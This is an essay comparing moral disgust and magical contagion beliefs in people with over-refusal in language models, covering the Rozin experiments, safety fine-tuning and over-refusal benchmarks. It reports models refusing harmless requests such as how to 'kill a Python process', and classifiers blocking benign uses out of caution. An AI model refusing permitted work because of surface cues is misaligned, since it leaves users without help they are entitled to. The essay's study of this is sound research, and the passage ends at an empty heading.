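# Moral disgust, contagion beliefs and over-refusal in language models

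## What are contagion beliefs and over-refusal, and why compare them?

Many people will not drink juice that a dead cockroach has touched, even when they know the cockroach was sterile. Some language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not explain how to "kill a Python process", programmers' phrase for stopping a running program. Both the juice and the answer would be harmless. Psychologists treat the reaction to the juice as a contagion belief, an intuition that a bad thing passes some of its badness to whatever it touches. AI researchers use the term over-refusal for a model's refusal of a harmless request.

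People who turn down the juice usually know they have no good reason to. Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007), in *Head versus heart*, report that participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologize when they admit this reluctance. The same people are also reluctant to drink apple juice from a brand-new bedpan.

The Python refusal is a real example from Kim and Kim's *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). The reply apologizes, declines, and recommends handling processes "in a safe and responsible manner". Kim and Kim had placed three sample refusals before the question, about revenge on a bully, torturing a friend and manipulating people. When they removed the stock apologies from those samples and kept only the reasons for declining, the model gave instructions for using the kill command.

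### Core disgust and moral disgust

The cockroach triggers what psychologists call core disgust, a revulsion at things that could carry disease or spoil food, such as faeces, rot and vermin. In *The laws of sympathetic magic*, Rozin and Nemeroff (1990) tie it closely to eating, using a 1941 definition from the psychiatrist Andras Angyal, "revulsion at the prospect of oral incorporation of an offensive substance". The usual evolutionary explanation is that the emotion keeps pathogens, parasites and toxins out of the body.

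People also report disgust at wrongdoing, such as incest, murder or fraud, and at wrongdoers. This is called moral disgust, and researchers dispute whether it is the same emotion as disgust at bad food. Paul Rozin, the psychologist behind much of this research, has argued that the two are continuous. *Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* (2013) sets out the argument that the response (a wrinkled nose, a raised lip, nausea, withdrawal) stayed constant over human evolution while its triggers expanded from bad food to bad conduct.

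The evidence is mixed on how closely moral disgust resembles core disgust. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2022) cites studies in which both activate the same facial muscle and a shared brain network, but also imaging studies that distinguish them. In *Differential involvement of the senses in disgust memories* (2024), moral disgust had a sensory profile close to that of fear, and both differed from core disgust. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (2018) raises the possibility that disgust is mainly a response to offences that involve something physically disgusting.

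This dispute affects how to explain contagion beliefs. If moral disgust is core disgust with more triggers, people may be reluctant to wear a murderer's laundered sweater for the same reason they recoil from a cockroach. If it is a different emotion, or partly a manner of speaking, that reluctance needs a separate explanation.

### The laws of contagion and similarity

The idea of contagion comes from anthropology. Between 1871 and 1902, Edwin Tylor, James Frazer and Marcel Mauss described patterns in the magical practices of traditional societies. Frazer's *The Golden Bough* (1890) reduced these patterns to two principles, that "like produces like" and that things once in contact "continue to act on each other at a distance" after they part. Frazer did not formally define either principle, as *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic* points out, and the working definitions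 used today come from psychologists.

The law of contagion is the intuition that contact passes on a property that lasts after the contact ends. The law of similarity is the intuition that what looks like a thing, or bears its name, shares its nature. Rozin and his co-authors also recognise association, a weaker effect related to similarity, as when people dislike an object that a hated person owned but never touched. The boundary between similarity and association is blurry. A new sweater labelled "convicted murderer" might repel people because the words remind them of murderers, which would be association, or because they respond to the words as if to a real murderer, which would be similarity.

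Psychologists came to these laws by accident while studying disgust at food. Rozin and April Fallon noticed that people rejected food that a cockroach or worm had touched, even when it left no trace they could see or taste. People also turned down a realistic fly made of candy. Rozin and Nemeroff recall that the results puzzled the researchers until they recognised them as textbook cases of Frazer's laws. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) then showed that the laws fit a range of everyday American behaviour.

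*Reversing the causal arrow* (Rozin, Dunn and Fedotova, 2018) compares contagion beliefs with the behaviour of real germs. People react to a trace of contact almost as strongly as to a large amount, a feature known as dose insensitivity. This is sensible for microbes, since a tiny quantity can make a person very ill. But the reaction also tends to be permanent and, unlike germs, sometimes survives thorough washing and sterilization. Most people are reluctant to put on Adolf Hitler's sweater, however clean it is. This apparent passing of badness from a wrongdoer to objects or people linked to them is called moral taint.

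This comparison concerns forward contagion, in which a thing's past contacts change how people treat it now. Many of the anthropologists' examples were of backward contagion, such as a sorcerer harming someone by burning a lock of their hair. Backward contagion has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It adds one of the likely ones and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions are good. Some of that text is dangerous or vile, so a model with only this training may well provide a poison recipe when asked for one.

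Safety training is the later stage in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. In its simplest form, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning, the developers write or collect pairs of requests and model replies. Most pairs are ordinary questions with helpful answers. A few are harmful requests with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the quantity that training then minimizes:

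$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\log p_\theta\big(\text{piece } k \text{ of reply } i \mid \text{request } i \text{ and the pieces before } k\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the mixed collection, and reply $i$ is the answer that the developers want for request $i$. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next piece of that reply, given the request and the reply so far. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to make the wanted reply more probable. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful requests.

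The formula has no term for harm, so the model's parameters come to reflect whatever features distinguish the refused requests in the training data from the rest. Intent to injure someone is one such feature, and the word "kill" is another if it appeared mostly in refused requests.

The other common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare replies and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. People tend to prefer refusals of harmful requests, so the model learns much the same lesson. Some refusals come from classifiers rather than the model. These are separate programs that companies run to screen traffic and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". Such refusals reflect a policy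 about safety margins and are weak evidence about what the model learned.

### Two ways to be wrong

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, made an early attempt to measure over-refusal, which they called exaggerated safety. They wrote 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", for example. They needed both sets because a model could do perfectly on the unsafe questions by refusing everything, or on the safe ones by answering everything.

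Evaluators therefore judge a model by two rates: the share of harmful requests that it refuses, which should be high, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which should be low. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the over-refusal rate as

$$\mathrm{ORR} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign request})$$

and pair it with a harmful compliance rate, the probability of unsafe output given a harmful request. The harmful compliance rate is not quite one minus the refusal rate on harmful requests, because a model can also answer a nasty question in a harmless way.

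Terms from signal detection can describe errors made by both people and models. A false alarm is avoiding something harmless, and a miss is failing to avoid something harmful. Pouring away safe juice and refusing the Python question are both false alarms.

Across 21 openly available models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, and compliance with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata-7B, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still produced unsafe output on 11.7% of harmful ones. Within a single model, however, Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests and of harmless lookalikes rose together as safety training went on. The two results are compatible. More of the same training probably increases both kinds of refusal, while developers differ a good deal in how well their training teaches models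 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Over-refusal has declined in the leading models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had very low rates of over-refusal in the policy areas it tested, and in July of that year it placed Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. The most striking examples come from older models, or from small open ones that researchers can retrain and whose internals they can examine.

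### The claim

The claim under examination is that contagion beliefs and over-refusal are both cheap rules that react to a cue instead of checking for harm.

A cue is something that often accompanies harm without being harm, like a cockroach or the word "kill". Following a rule based on cues takes less work than finding out whether the juice is sterile or what the question means. Psychologists have long suggested that people take rules that are right about germs and overextend them to matters such as character. Röttger and colleagues concluded that language models often rely on "overly simplistic and superficial decision rules", such as refusing whenever the word "killing" appears.

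*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes the idea of a cue more precise for models. It defines a refusal trigger as the wording left after removing the openly harmful part of a harmful training request. For example, if a request asks for ways into a locked car in order to steal it, removing the theft leaves a question that anyone might ask after locking their keys inside.

The phrase "instead of checking" makes the claim ambiguous. It could mean that nobody checks, or that someone checks and the result changes nothing. The second meaning seems to fit people who know that the cockroach is sterile and still push the glass away. Whether any model is in a comparable position is an open empirical question.

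The comparison between contagion beliefs and over-refusal is an analogy. Studies of people record ratings, prices and choices, while studies of models record how often a refusal appears and sometimes the numerical activity inside the network. Researchers cannot infer how a network computes from results about sweaters, or what anyone feels from results about networks. Nor does a refusal imply disgust, even when researchers describe it in emotional words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), for example, defines a model's "fear" of a word as the change in refusal rate that the word causes, a difference between two percentages.

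The analogy can suggest tests. Psychologists have spent decades varying the conditions under which people avoid harmless things, and most of those variations have some counterpart for a model.

| Property | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance and names | Fudge in the shape of dog faeces; sugar under a cyanide label | A request that shares a word with a harmful one, such as "coke" for the drink |
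| Mere contact | A sterile cockroach touches the juice | An unrelated alarming word sits in the request |
| Quantity | A trace against a large amount | One alarming word against several |
| Time and cleansing | Years pass, or someone washes the sweater | The conversation moves on, or the user explains an innocent purpose |
| Knowledge of harmlessness | The person knows that the object is safe | The model, when asked separately, classifies the request as safe |
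| Audience | Other people can see the contact | The prompt indicates that someone will read or judge the reply |
| Cost of avoiding | Avoidance takes money or effort | Training penalizes refusals of harmless requests |

Some of these pairings are close, such as mere contact, which applies almost directly to models. When Zhang and colleagues added one irrelevant harm word to requests that eight models had otherwise answered, refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Other pairings need more interpretation. Washing a sweater removes something physical, but an earlier message normally stays in the text that the model processes. Changing the subject is therefore closer to putting the sweater in a drawer.

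The cost of avoidance is even harder to match in a language model. Rozin and colleagues found in 2007 that people set aside their magical reluctance more often when asked how much they would pay to avoid the object. A model loses no money by refusing, so any pressure against refusing has to come from its developers, through the examples and rewards they choose in training.

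## What happens when a harmless thing has touched, resembles or is named after a bad one?

Most of the classic examples of the laws of contagion and similarity come from a 1986 study in which Rozin and colleagues tested 50 people with a dead cockroach, fudge, laundered shirts, darts and two bottles of sugar. They reported a great deal of evidence for both laws in all 50 people.

### The 1986 experiments

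The cockroach was sterile and touched the juice only briefly, but afterwards the subjects found the juice undesirable. Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a 'Dogfood Sandwich'* (2013) quotes the economist William Schulze and his co-authors, who say the juice's average rating fell by more than 100 points. They were describing several of the early cockroach studies, so the figure may not apply to these 50 people. If it refers to the 200-point scale on which the 1986 subjects rated sugar water, the rating fell by more than half the scale's range.

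A person can have a similar effect. Subjects wanted a laundered shirt less if someone they merely disliked had worn it than if the wearer was someone they liked or had no feelings about.

The fudge and dart experiments tested the law of similarity. People rejected perfectly good fudge shaped like dog faeces, and they threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked, even though a hole in a photograph hurts nobody. The dart result is a useful addition because it involves nothing disgusting or edible.

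Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007), in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, argue that problems with the original method made the fudge result hard to interpret. They showed 105 people photographs of edible things such as chocolate, inedible things such as a jumper, disgusting things such as faeces, and mixtures such as chocolate in the shape of faeces. People rated how disgusting each object was in general, then as a possible food. As the paper's title indicates, thinking of the objects as food changed the ratings substantially. So the reaction to the fudge probably comes partly from its shape and partly from the prospect of eating it.

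The cyanide test is the easiest to examine closely because a blogger, Wright, copied out the procedure and results in *The effect of total bullshit*. The experimenter set out two brown chemical bottles, each about a quarter full of white powder. One label read "Sucrose (Table sugar)". The other read "Sodium Cyanide" and had a red "Poison" sticker beneath it. The experimenter explained that both bottles were new and held only sugar, and that the cyanide label had never been near cyanide. Using a new spoon for each bottle, the experimenter stirred half a spoonful from each into a separate cup of water.

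Subjects marked on a 200-millimetre line how much they would like to drink from each cup, then took a sip from the one they preferred. Of the 50 subjects, 41 preferred the cup from the bottle labelled as sugar. The cyanide label lowered the average rating by about 31 points. When asked to explain their choice, most either mentioned the label or gave no answer, and only one suggested that the bottle might really contain cyanide.

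Rozin and colleagues worried that more people had silently doubted the contents, so they repeated the test and let the subjects apply the labels. The experimenter poured sugar from a shop-bought box into two empty bottles and handed over two labels, and the subject chose which bottle got which. The average gap between the cups was 16.5 points, about half as large as before but still statistically significant.

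That smaller number is hard to interpret. The new cyanide label was missing the red "Poison" sticker by mistake, which probably weakened it. Rozin and colleagues also at first gave the second test only to people who had shown a substantial preference in the first, leaving out 12 subjects, which would inflate the average. But even if all 12 had shown no preference, the mean gap across the 50 subjects would still have been about 12.5 points, so some aversion remained even though people had chosen for themselves which bottle to call poison.

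### Labels that deny the poison

Psychologists call this reaction to the label nominal realism, which means treating a name as if it were part of the thing it names. Jean Piaget used the term for young children who think that the sun could not have had any other name. The adults in the cyanide test would have rejected that idea if asked, but their ratings still changed as if the word had made the contents slightly poisonous.

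Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, found the usual reluctance towards food falsely labelled as toxic. They also found some reluctance to choose or consume food truthfully labelled "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison". They called this the neglect of negatives, meaning that people respond to the alarming word and give too little weight to the "not".

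*Peut-on s'assurer contre la pensée magique ?* (Bieulac-Scott, 2003) describes another version of the experiment, in which one bottle was labelled "this is not sugar" and the other "this is not sodium cyanide". Anyone who took the labels literally would prefer the second bottle, because its label rules out a poison, while the first label rules out what the bottle should contain. People tended to prefer the first bottle, though less strongly than with the plain labels.

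"Neglect" is a little too strong, because the negation reduced the effect without eliminating it. There are at least two possible explanations. The word "cyanide" may call up the idea of poison before the rest of the phrase can correct it. Or people may reason, sensibly, that nobody would label sugar "not poison" unless there were some cause for concern. A shopper could reject a loaf of bread marked "contains no rat droppings" for this second reason, without any magical belief.

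Later work suggests that context also matters. Rubaltelli and Slovic (2008), in *Affective reactions and context-dependent processing of negations*, compared descriptions that listed good features with descriptions that denied bad ones. Across three experiments, the context in which people evaluated the options affected how they processed the denials, and their feelings and preferences shifted accordingly. The 1990 result is therefore unlikely to reflect a fixed way that people process the word "not".

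### The claimed properties of contagion

Rozin and Nemeroff later described several rules of contagion: it requires physical contact, a trace is enough, the effect lasts, bad qualities transfer more readily than good ones, and cleaning only partly removes it. The quality of the evidence varies considerably from rule to rule.

The neatest single experiment is on contact. *Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) describes how Natalie Fedotova and Rozin compared a brand-new copy of *Mein Kampf*, which Hitler had never touched, with an English dictionary he had used. People were more averse to the dictionary, even though *Mein Kampf* is much more strongly associated with Hitler. If contagion were only a matter of being reminded of him, they should have been more averse to *Mein Kampf*.

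Dose insensitivity is not absolute. Some of the best evidence comes from a "chain of contagion" task, in which an experimenter touches a clean pencil to something contaminated, touches a second clean pencil to the first, and continues until there are 12. The psychologists Laura Kim and Nancy Kim (2011) write in *A proximity effect in adults' contamination intuitions* that judgments of contamination fall along the chain but never come close to zero. People therefore take dilution into account, but much less than the physical facts warrant, since by the twelfth pencil there may be nothing left to transfer.

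Rozin sees the same habit in how Americans think about diet. In remarks that Bieulac-Scott quotes, he describes adults who avoid even traces of sugar, fat or salt because they assume that anything harmful in large amounts must be harmful in any amount. This example fits the idea more loosely than the pencils do, since someone who refuses all salt may simply find that easier than measuring it, without feeling that salt contaminates the food.

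Permanence means that the effect does not fade with time. *Magical contagion beliefs operate in reactions of Americans to COVID-19* (2023) reports a test from June 2020 in which American adults read about various exposures to live coronavirus. A majority showed each of four features: a focus on physical contact, and insensitivity to elapsed time, to sterilization and to dose. The result is impressive, but coronavirus is a poor test case for magical thinking in particular. The virus was real and new, and in the first months of the pandemic the public had good reason to distrust any assurance about how long it lasted on a surface. Some of what looks like a belief in permanence could have been ordinary caution.

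The claim that bad things are more contagious than good ones rests partly on a thought experiment. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman point out that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a delicious meal, but contact with a favourite food doesn't make a plate of cockroaches fit to eat. They conclude that there is no "anticockroach". They also cite a Russian saying that one spoonful of tar is enough to ruin a whole barrel of honey, while adding honey to tar does not improve it. Similarly, in the Hindu caste system, food prepared by a lower caste can lower a person's status, but food prepared by a higher caste does not raise it.

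Rozin and Royzman attribute the asymmetry to germs, which multiply from a tiny amount and have no obvious beneficial counterpart. They suggest that the response later spread to other parts of life, including morality. This is an evolutionary hypothesis, and the examples do little to test it, because cockroaches and favourite foods may not be equally intense to begin with. Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that good and bad things are generally hard to match for strength.

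Stavrova and colleagues asked 259 American adults to value a sweater on a nine-point scale. A sweater that an evil person had worn scored 3.20, compared with 4.96 for one with no information about its owner. A sweater worn by someone "incredibly moral and a pillar of the community" scored 4.89, so the wearer's virtue did not raise the rating. Stavrova and colleagues caution that high ratings in most of their studies may have left little room for a positive effect to show, but this is hardly a problem for a sweater rated about 5 out of 9.

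Other researchers, however, have found that people value some objects more because an admired person has owned them. In one of Stavrova's experiments, students in Tanzania offered an average of 1,360 shillings for music they believed was by a humanitarian, 418 for the same music with no information about its composer, and 196 if they believed the composer was a murderer. A few very generous offers seem to have produced the high average for the humanitarian, and the difference between the humanitarian and the unknown composer was not statistically significant.

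### Washing and burning

The best way to tell magical contagion from a fear of germs is to see how people react to an object after it has been cleaned, since anyone who worries only about infection should relax once it is sterile. In 1994 Nemeroff and Rozin interviewed people about how a contaminated object could be made acceptable, and found that sterilizing, deodorizing and even burning it did not completely remove the aversion. Some people described a sweater that a "creepy person" had worn as "creepy" itself.

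Nemeroff and Rozin used these interviews to distinguish two models of what passes between things. In a physical model, the object carries germs or some other residue. In a spiritual model, it carries its source's non-material essence. Washing should remove a residue, but it is unclear what it would do to an essence. A person can hold both models at once, which would explain why cleaning often helps but is not enough.

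Public resistance to recycled water raises the same problem outside the laboratory. Modern plants can turn wastewater into drinking water, but opponents sum up their objection as "toilet to tap". In *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, Rozin, Haddad and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and attributed the resistance largely to psychology. Recycled water is a less clear-cut case than a sterile cockroach, because a treatment plant can break down, and residents who can't inspect it may doubt the operator more than the treatment process.

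In a 2018 study of backward contagion, Rozin and colleagues asked 206 American adults how they would feel if a convicted rapist or a personal enemy got hold of something of theirs. On a scale where 0 meant extremely uncomfortable and 50 was neutral, people rated a rapist keeping their signature at 15.8. If the rapist burned the signature, the rating rose to 40.8. A further survey with a wider range of objects again found that burning nearly removed the discomfort, while giving the object away or losing track of it did not.

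This surprised Rozin and colleagues, because it reverses sorcery, where burning the object does the harm. Their American respondents were apparently more worried about who had the object. That worry is easier to understand without magic, since a criminal could forge a signature he kept but not one he burned. The 1994 and 2018 results also concern different fears. Someone deciding whether to touch a murderer's sweater wants the badness gone from the sweater, while someone whose diary is in a murderer's house mostly wants the murderer not to have it.

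### Contamination without contact

People in the 2018 survey were also about as uncomfortable with a rapist keeping a printed copy of their own signature (14.3) as with a rapist keeping the original (15.8). If contact alone caused the discomfort, the copy should have bothered them less, because their hand had never touched it.

Kim and Kim tested the contact rule directly by giving 30 students two short stories, each about three colleagues. In one, a man tortures and kills people inside an abandoned building. One colleague, unaware of this, rests outside the building on the walk to work, and another drives to work by a different route. In the other story, a passenger on a plane vomits neatly into a bag while one colleague sits in the row behind and another sits at the back. The students then rated each colleague's sweater from the first story and uneaten apple from the second, all thoroughly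 washed, from −100 (the most unpleasant thing imaginable) to +100 (the most pleasant).

A separate group of ten students all agreed that no particle of gore or vomit could have reached either innocent colleague's belongings. Kim and Kim still repeated the experiment with 40 new students, this time stating before every rating that no contaminating particles had touched the object.

| Whose sweater or apple | Average rating, objects washed | Average rating, students also told that no particles had touched the object |
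|---|---|---|
| The killer or the sick passenger | −60.8 | −44.9 |
| The colleague nearby | −15.6 | +13.1 |
| The colleague far away | +16.5 | +29.5 |

Both groups found the nearby colleague's things less desirable than the distant colleague's. Kim and Kim call this a proximity effect, and suggest that people apply what they know about airborne infection even where nothing could have travelled through the air. In an earlier study, many three- and four-year-olds also rejected juice that a bug had merely been near, while most seven- and eight-year-olds rejected it only if the bug had fallen in.

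The explicit reassurance, however, halved the gap between near and far, from 32 points to 16, though the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students in the second group also rated the nearby colleague's things positively on average, so they were slightly less keen on them rather than repelled. Contact still mattered far more than distance, with a gap of 58 points between the killer's or sick passenger's things and the nearby colleague's.

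Each student also rated all three objects in turn, which invited comparison. Kim and Kim reply that people in such designs are usually willing to say when a detail makes no difference to them. That is fair, but association could still affect the ratings, because a sweater worn outside a murder scene is linked to a murder, unlike one worn on an ordinary drive.

Stavrova and colleagues describe an effect they call intention-based contagion, in which people are put off by objects that a bad person designed but never touched or came near. In their sweater experiment, a sweater designed by an evil person scored 4.25, against 5.10 for one with no information about its designer. The drop was larger for a sweater that the evil person had worn, and the thought of wearing that one produced more disgust.

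Their next experiment compared moral badness with disease. They asked 401 adults to imagine a coat that a local artist had either worn or designed. The artist was described as evil and recently imprisoned, a pillar of the community, sick with a contagious lung disease, or in perfect health. An evil artist lowered the coat's value by about 2.2 points compared with a good one, whether the artist had worn the coat or only designed it. A sick artist lowered its value by 4.4 points after wearing it, and by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, after designing it.

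People therefore applied the contact rule to disease, where it is roughly correct, but not to evil. This complicates the usual explanation that people simply extend a theory of germs to wickedness, because they should then have extended the contact rule too. Something else seems to matter when the badness is moral, and psychologists disagree about whether it is an imagined essence or a concern about what owning the thing would imply about the owner.

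Stavrova and colleagues favor essence as the explanation, and they used experiments with music to try to rule out plain association. In one, people listened to a minute of drumming while they read a newspaper story about a school shooter or about a man who had saved a stranger's life. The story affected their opinion of the music only if they believed that the man in it was the composer. In another, people heard a 20-second piece and then chose between another 20 seconds by the same composer and 40 seconds by someone else. Of those told that the composer had murdered schoolchildren, 72% chose the longer piece, compared with 36% of those told that he had rescued people from a fire.

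These results count against the idea that badness rubs off on whatever happens to be present, but they are weaker evidence for essence. A composer is much more closely connected to a piece than someone who appears in a newspaper being read while it plays, so a sophisticated association theory would predict the same result. The other support for essence comes from the sweater experiment, where only people who agreed that the sweater contained something of its wearer or designer valued the evil person's sweater less. But they answered the questions about essence after rating the sweater, and someone who has just turned down a sweater may be readier to agree that there is something wrong with it.

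In the final experiment, an inventor creates a device that could do great good or great harm. People rated the device less moral when its inventor was "known for cruel experiments on human subjects" than when the inventor was virtuous, 3.00 against 5.36 on a nine-point scale. When they imagined that the device had broken and could no longer do anything, the cruel inventor's device still scored 1.3 points lower. Whether the inventor was brilliant or dull did not affect how intelligent the device seemed.

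The philosopher Doran accounts for both the contact rule and its exceptions by distinguishing contamination beliefs from contamination "aliefs", philosophers' term for automatic responses that can conflict with what a person believes. On his account, these responses ignore the norms about contact, so merely seeing a disgusting object can trigger them. He uses this to explain an old theory that a pregnant woman's frightening or ugly experiences could cause marks, deformities or even bad character in her child. People found this plausible for a long time, even though the child's only connection to the sight was through the mother's eyes.

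### Do people hold a magical belief at all?

Psychologists who talk of laws and essences assume that people who push the glass away believe, at some level, that something is wrong with it. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer disputes this in *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking” ?*, a 2011 post on the Cognition and Culture website. He accepts the experiments but objects to the inference psychologists draw from them.

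Boyer's example is a choice between two glasses of water from one jug, labelled "H2O" and "vomit". The usual reasoning is that people who choose the H2O glass prefer it, and that they prefer it because they believe the other glass contains something bad. Boyer argues that this assumes the mind keeps all its beliefs in one store and consults them whenever it makes a decision. He thinks the mind consists of many specialized systems, each of which responds only to certain kinds of information.

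A threat-detection system responds to signs of dangerous substances, and the word "vomit" is such a sign. The system can't use the fact that "I stuck this label on myself", so its response doesn't change. Other systems can use that fact, but it shows only that the glasses are the same, which gives no reason to choose either. The threat system therefore determines the choice, and the person picks the H2O glass without any part of their mind ever believing that the other glass was contaminated. Boyer thinks that people who say "it's silly but I can't help it", or talk of bad magic, are explaining their own behaviour after the event.

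This reluctance is about as close as psychology comes to the simple rule examined here, a response to a cue that runs separately from any check for harm. It fits the neglect of negatives well, because a system that reacts to the word "cyanide" might easily fail to process the word "not". It also fits the finding that people give up much of their reluctance when money is involved, since a weak response should give way to a good reason to override it.

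The tie-breaker account explains why 41 of 50 people chose one cup of sugar water over another that was equally good, but it fits other results less well. It does not easily explain why a cockroach would lower a drink's rating by half the scale, unless the threat system can also have a very strong effect. It also does not obviously explain why people would call a broken machine immoral, since the machine threatens nobody and people were not asked whether to avoid it.

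Readers of the post proposed simpler explanations. Gordon Ingram suggested ordinary conditioning. People would not like to drink from a cup marked "vomit" because they expect it to make them feel bad, and they are probably right. Rozin and colleagues had noted in 1986 that contagion and similarity correspond to the two basic laws of association, contiguity and similarity, and had run a small conditioning study to develop the parallel. Ingram also proposed a test to distinguish a reflex from a sincere belief. A sick person who merely dislikes the label could easily swallow medicine from the cup, but one who believed in bad magic might refuse it.

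Another reader, Don Gardner, recalled a thought experiment that H. O. Mounce published in 1973, in which you push a pin into the eye of a good portrait of your mother. Most people would hesitate, though many could overcome their reluctance. Your mother then goes blind in that eye. Mounce asks who could avoid thinking that the pin had somehow caused it, and who could go on to pierce the other eye. If he is right, a reflex can turn into a magical belief more easily than Boyer allows, because a single coincidence can be enough.

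If Boyer is right that the threat system cannot use what people know about the label, a better explanation of the label should not reduce their aversion. If a convincing reason for the label did reduce it, at least some of the original reluctance would look like suspicion.

Subjects who hesitated out of suspicion would not be irrational or superstitious. A stranger in a laboratory who produces a bottle marked "Sodium Cyanide" and insists that it is only sugar is behaving oddly, and a person may hesitate without knowing exactly what could be wrong. On this view, people do check for harm but can't rule it out.

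Only one of the 50 subjects in 1986 mentioned that the powder might really be cyanide, and the effect persisted when people had watched the sugar come out of the box. This is evidence against the idea that subjects avoided the sugar because they feared real poison, but people do not always admit their doubts to the person they doubt. The experimenter's script, as Wright quotes it, may also have raised doubts, because the experimenter tells subjects several times that the powder is sugar but never explains why anyone would want to label it as cyanide.

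## Does immorality itself contaminate, or do people fear being seen with it?

In 2010 the Canadian military burned the uniform of a convicted serial killer and rapist, although it normally passes used equipment on to other personnel. Nobody thought the cloth was dangerous, whereas suspicion of a hidden danger might explain some hesitation over a bottle marked "Sodium Cyanide". *Contamination, association, or social communication* (Fedotova and Rozin, 2018) mentions the uniform together with houses where murders took place. People have demolished such houses, then crushed the rubble and taken it away to try to erase them.

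There are three main explanations for this kind of behaviour. Rozin's own is that people treat a killer's uniform as if contact had left some of his essence in it, which could pass to the next wearer. A simpler one is that the uniform reminds people of the killer, and they don't enjoy thinking about him. Or people may be protecting their reputations, because someone who wears the uniform might seem not to mind what the killer did.

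Burning the uniform makes sense under all three explanations, because it destroys whatever the cloth carries, removes the reminder, and shows the public what the military thinks of the man. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the explanations make different predictions.

| Account | What people want to avoid | What should make the object more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | Something of the wrongdoer that is now in the object | Gloves, or cleaning if people imagine the essence as a residue |
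| Reminder | Thinking about the wrongdoer | Changing how the object looks, such as reknitting a sweater into a scarf |
| Reputation | Seeming to approve of the wrongdoer | Privacy, or hiding the object |

Nemeroff and Rozin had used the contrast between cleaning and reknitting in their 1994 interviews. Most people's answers fitted the idea of a physical residue when the source was hepatitis or faeces, but the fit was less clear when it was an evil person. The interviews therefore made the reminder account more plausible for moral taint than for germs.

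### Is the object only a reminder?

Fedotova and Rozin asked 131 American adults about four pairs of things. In each pair, one had touched something bad, and the other was connected with the bad thing but had never touched it. People said which reminded them more of the bad thing, and then which they would rather hold, wear or drink.

| Touched the source | Only associated with it | Chose the associated item as the stronger reminder | Preferred the associated item | Preferred the touched item |
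|---|---|---|---|---|
| English dictionary that Hitler used | New copy of *Mein Kampf* | 68.7% | 47.3% | 42.7% |
| Laundered blanket that al-Qaeda members used | New blanket that looks like the al-Qaeda flag | 58.8% | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| Water recycled from human waste | Bottled water in a new urine cup | 38.9% | 68.7% | 22.9% |
| Juice with a sterile cockroach dipped in it | Sealed juice with a cockroach on the label | 15.3% | 92.4% | 5.3% |

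Most people said that *Mein Kampf* reminded them of Hitler more than his dictionary did, yet they were about equally willing to hold either (62 people to 56). Stavrova and colleagues overstate this result when they say that people were more averse to the dictionary.

Fedotova and Rozin base their argument on individuals' answers instead of totals. Of the 62 people who would rather hold *Mein Kampf*, 39 had also said it was the stronger reminder of Hitler. If people avoided such objects only because of what they call to mind, hardly anyone should have given that pair of answers. About half of those who chose the flag blanket, and 30% of those who chose the urine cup, had also called their choice the stronger reminder.

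This is a good argument against the view that reminders explain everything, but a weaker one for essence. The 56 people who preferred Hitler's dictionary chose the object he had handled, which essence alone would not predict. In two of the other pairs, people had ordinary reasons to prefer the untouched item, because a blanket that strangers have used and water that was once sewage could both seem unhygienic. The cockroach pair produced the most lopsided preference, but it doesn't help decide between the accounts, since most people who saw a difference also thought the dipped juice was the stronger reminder.

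For the reminder account to hold, touching would also have to strengthen the mental link between a bad person and an object, because people are far more averse to things he used than to things he merely owned. Fedotova and Rozin tested this with a memory task. They showed 194 people 24 photographs of paired objects, such as a teddy bear and a lemon, and asked them to count the edible ones. The objects in a photograph were 12 inches apart, 2 inches apart, just touching, or interacting, like a belt wound around a pineapple. Afterwards people saw one object from each pair and tried to pick its partner from a list of ten.

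Out of six pairs of each type, people remembered an average of 2.38 when the objects were far apart, 2.39 when they touched, and 2.70 when they interacted. So contact alone did not make one object a better reminder of the other.

Fedotova and Rozin accept a reviewer's objection that real cases of contagion usually look more like the belt and the pineapple than like two objects side by side. The cockroach goes into the juice, for example, and a sweater wraps around its owner. They reply that the amount of contact should then make a big difference to memory but has only a small effect on contagion. That is reasonable, but they tested only memory in this experiment, and they say the comparison needs further work.

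### Gloves for tearing up a shirt

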